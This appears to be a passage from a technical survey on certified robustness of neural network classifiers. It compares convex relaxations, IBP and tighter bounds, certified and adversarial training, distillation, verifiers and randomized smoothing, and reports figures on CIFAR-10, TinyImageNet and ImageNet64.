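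Multi-neuron relaxations fix this example but not every network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, construct a network whose first layer maps a square of inputs onto a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). A convex set that contains both tips must contain their midpoint (1, 1), which no input reaches. If the later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the true minimum is 1, but the relaxation can't give a lower bound above 0. Scaling the output makes the error arbitrarily large. Relaxations that span several layers also fail if they cover only a fixed fraction of the network, because extra layers that leave their input unchanged can separate the first layer from the layers that compute the sum.

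Mao and colleagues prove that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some network for which a multi-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds on a chosen input region. Their general construction clips the output to its true range, so that range must be known in advance. The result still shows that two networks can compute the same function while only one of them is easy to verify, but it doesn't establish whether training finds that one.

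### Why looser bounds often train better

At larger budgets, training on a tighter bound often gives a higher certified loss, though one would expect a lower one. Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 while gradually raising the ℓ∞ budget to 8/255. They compared IBP with two tighter bounds, CROWN-IBP (without its usual mixture of IBP bounds) and COAP, an early linear relaxation. They also designed their own bound to be both tight and smooth.

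| Training bound | Training loss at the start | Best test error |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.64 | 73.19% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.20 | 75.82% |
| COAP | 0.85 | 73.91% |
| Tight and smooth | 1.20 | 70.92% |

The tighter methods started with a lower loss but lost their advantage as the budget grew. Lee and colleagues trace this to the shape of the loss. A linear relaxation bounds each score by a linear function g·x + b, whose maximum over the budget is

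g·x + ε‖g‖∗ + b.

The slope g depends on the network's weights. If a small update changes g sharply, the gradient of the training loss can also change sharply, and the next step may point in a poor direction. Lee and colleagues bound the change in the gradient by three terms, two of which measure how fast g changes with the weights. IBP uses constant bounds, so g is zero and both terms vanish.

That is only an upper bound on roughness, so it doesn't prove that tighter relaxations must train badly. The experiments are stronger evidence. IBP's loss varied much less along the gradient direction, and the smooth bound started with the same loss as CROWN-IBP but ended with an error almost 5 points lower.

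Some relaxations also make the loss jump. CROWN-IBP bounds an undecided ReLU from below either by its input v or by zero, depending on whether the input's range extends further above zero or below it. At the bottom of the range, the lower bound is −1 if the range is −1 to 1.01, but 0 if the range is −1.01 to 1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the bound by 1. In a 2022 study of this problem, Jovanović and colleagues identified continuity and sensitivity (how strongly the loss responds to the weights) as the properties that matter for optimisation. Baader and colleagues report that only IBP did well on both.

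Tighter bounds do sometimes outperform looser ones, however. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) found that COAP, the tightest relaxation they tested, was the best certified training method for ℓ2 budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. This fits the learning curves of Lee and colleagues, in which the tighter methods led while the budget was small.

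### Certified training against adversarial training

The 2023 study mainly compared certified training with adversarial training. De Bartolomeis and colleagues used a convolutional network on MNIST, a residual network on CIFAR-10 and a wide residual network on TinyImageNet. They measured all the robust errors with AutoAttack, so a loose verifier at test time could not affect the comparison. The table shows how many percentage points higher the errors were after certified training than after adversarial training.

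| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget | Extra standard error | Extra robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.75 | up to 2 | 6 for ℓ2, below zero for ℓ∞ |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36/255 | up to 25 | up to 15 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 5/255 | up to 35 | up to 20 |

Attacks may miss more errors on adversarially trained networks, which would make the values in the last column too high. The study also left out methods that mix attacks with IBP, such as SABR, which have smaller shortfalls.

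To find out what widens the gap, De Bartolomeis and colleagues used an artificial dataset with two classes on concentric spheres in ten dimensions, with radii that differed by 20. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units on 500 points, using COAP or adversarial training. In one experiment, the adversary could move a point by up to 5, but only along one of k random perpendicular directions. As k grew, one of these directions was more likely to point towards the other class, and the gap between the two training methods rose to 25 percentage points in standard error and 45 in robust error.

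Both losses and the optimum are known in this case, which is rare. Searching along k lines gives the exact adversarial loss on the test points without a verifier. The optimal loss L* is zero because a classifier with its threshold halfway between the spheres withstands any move shorter than 10. The adversarially trained network had the same architecture as COAP's, but its adversarial loss was 45 points lower. Apart from sampling error, at least 45 points of COAP's loss were therefore training shortfall and not inherent to the architecture.

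The gap also grew steadily with the ℓ2 budget, both on the spheres and on CIFAR-10. Moving the spheres closer together at a fixed budget of 4 widened it to as much as 30 points in standard error and 35 in robust error. Adding attack directions on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2.5 had a weaker effect, with gaps of up to 15 points in standard error and 5 in robust error.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that undecided ReLU units connect these factors. A relaxation loses precision mainly at units whose sign it cannot determine, and all three changes increased the number of such units during training. They could not vary that number alone, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

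### What a robust teacher recovers

The more recent distillation results show how much of the lost robustness changes to training alone can regain. De Palma compares students with adversarially trained teachers that have the same seven-layer architecture. CC-IBP is the certified training method without a teacher, and CC-Dist adds one. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. All accuracies are percentages measured under AutoAttack.

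| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | Teacher | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.0 | 70.6 | 73.3 | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 41.6 | 6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.0 | 32.3 | 34.2 | 55% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 16.8 | 18.4 | 25.3 | 19% |

The student figures are averages over six runs, while each teacher is a single network. The gain at 8/255 is within the noise. Distillation also failed to help SABR and MTL-IBP, two other certified training methods, at 8/255, although it improved both at 2/255.

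De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255, since Lipschitz-bounded networks do better there. But the teacher is also a ReLU network of the same size, and it withstood attacks on 41.6% of images. Unless the attacks missed many errors, the limitation must lie in the ReLU networks that verifiers can handle, or in the methods for training them.

Students did worse when their teachers had ordinary training than when their teachers were robust, so the benefit does not come merely from imitating a second, more accurate network.

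### Stronger verifiers on the same network

If a network was not trained to make it easier to verify, a stronger verifier can close most of the gap between its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy. In the MNIST experiments by Maleki and Adibi described earlier, replacing the linear verifier with the semidefinite one closed 46 of 48 points at a budget of 0.1, and using both verifiers closed 22 of 28 points at 0.25. For their second network, trained with a linear relaxation, the semidefinite verifier added only 6 points at 0.1.

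For the best current networks, extra computing time adds little. Kaulen and colleagues could cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 without changing which networks came out best. On TinyImageNet, 250 seconds were enough. A better algorithm could still help, since the images that remain unsettled after 1,000 seconds may be too hard for current branch and bound methods.

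Better verifiers can also help indirectly, because training can then put less weight on making the network easy to verify. De Palma varied how strongly the student imitates its teacher on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Certified accuracy peaked at a weaker level of imitation with low-compute verifiers than with branch and bound. Stronger imitation made the network more robust but harder to verify, and only branch and bound could certify the added robustness.

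Even branch and bound certifies only part of the robustness that distillation adds. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, CC-Dist raised accuracy under attack by 1.6 points but certified accuracy by only 0.9 points. The gains were 2.3 and 1.2 points on TinyImageNet, and 1.6 and 0.6 points on ImageNet64.

Multi-neuron relaxations might close some of the gap. Mao and colleagues prove that branch and bound, even with the worst splitting order, never needs more cases with the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation than with single-neuron bounds. In one family of networks, it needs exponentially fewer. However, each case takes longer to solve, and Mao and colleagues leave practical algorithms to future work.

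### Learning from a limited sample

A classifier can also fall short because its training data are not enough to determine the best decision boundary. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the size of this effect for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and identity covariance. The learner is not given μ. It has only n labelled examples and the prior distribution of μ, in which each coordinate is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/m.

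The calculation has three steps:

1. The learner multiplies each example by its label (+1 or −1), averages the results and shrinks the average by a factor of n/(m + n). This gives its best estimate of the mean, μ̂.
2. From the learner's point of view, a new example of the first class is normal with mean μ̂ and variance s² = 1 + 1/(m + n) in each coordinate.
3. The earlier Gaussian formula now applies with μ̂ in place of μ. The lowest expected loss is Q(α*/s), where α* is the length of μ̂ after the adversary has shortened it as much as the budget allows.

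Averaging this loss over all possible μ̂ gives the minimum for any learning rule whatsoever. (The printed theorem leaves out s, which is very close to 1 when m + n is large.)

Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, m is 100 and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.05. The lowest expected losses are then approximately:

| Training examples | No adversary | ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 30 | below 0.001% | 4% |
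| 100 | below 0.001% | 0.01% |
| μ known exactly | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

Ten examples are plenty for ordinary classification but far too few for robust classification. The true coordinates typically have a size of 0.1, twice the adversary's budget of 0.05. After ten examples, the learner's estimates typically have a size of only 0.03, so the adversary can cancel most of them.

Schmidt and colleagues had earlier studied the case in which m grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of coordinates. According to Bhagoji and colleagues, Schmidt's group proved that the number of examples needed for robust learning lies between constant multiples of ε²d/log d and ε²d. In the example above, ε²d is 25. The exact formula removes the logarithmic gap between the two bounds.

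The optimal rule here is a linear classifier, which a verifier can check exactly, so the losses in the last column are also certified losses. With ten examples, the whole 30% is due to having too little data. The three-part split counts this as training shortfall, although a better optimiser could not remove it.

Both De Bartolomeis and colleagues and De Palma compare image networks on test images, so their results do not separate poor fitting from poor generalisation. De Bartolomeis and colleagues argue that COAP's failure on the spheres at large budgets does not come from a lack of data, because 500 points is a large sample in ten dimensions. Adversarial training succeeds on the same points, which supports their argument.

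### Smoothing in high dimensions

Randomized smoothing has a separate problem with ℓ∞ budgets. Its Gaussian certificate covers an ℓ2 ball, and the corners of an ℓ∞ box with d coordinates are √d times as far from the centre as its faces. Covering an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore requires certifying an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, and 12.2 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

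With 100,000 samples, the largest radius the method can certify is about 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying the required radius therefore takes noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.46 for CIFAR-10 and 3.2 for the larger photograph, on pixel values that run only from 0 to 1. The base classifier has to recognise images under that much noise, and at these minimum levels it must give every sample the same label.

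The difficulty is greatest when a classifier depends on fine detail that averaging pixels would destroy. Higher resolution alone does not cause it. If someone enlarges a picture by copying each pixel, the classifier can average the copies to cancel the extra noise.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues cite two 2020 papers, by Blum and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, on the resulting trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Like the 1/√d limits described earlier, this obstacle applies to certificates that use only the class probabilities at one input. It gives no lower bound on L* and does not affect networks trained with IBP.

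### How large each part is

De Palma's results allow a rough division of the certified loss for one method, CC-Dist. All figures are in percentage points.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Certified loss | Verification gap, at most | Teacher's advantage | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 35.6 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 58.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 72.4 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 65.8 |
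| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 85.9 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 74.7 |

The verification gap is at most the difference between certified and attack-tested loss. The teacher's advantage over the student is an estimate of how much of the training shortfall a known method already avoids with the same architecture. This estimate would be too high if the attacks missed more errors on the teacher than on the student.

The remainder is the teacher's own loss under attack, which combines L* with any shortfall from the teacher's training and architecture. These experiments do not separate the two. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the record accuracy under attack is 74%, set by a much larger network. If the attacks missed few of that network's errors, L* is at most about 26%, and at least 32 of the teacher's 58.4 points of loss come from its architecture, training method or training data. Researchers have measured a shortfall without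 relying on the strength of an attack only on artificial data, such as the spheres and the Gaussian classes, where L* is known.
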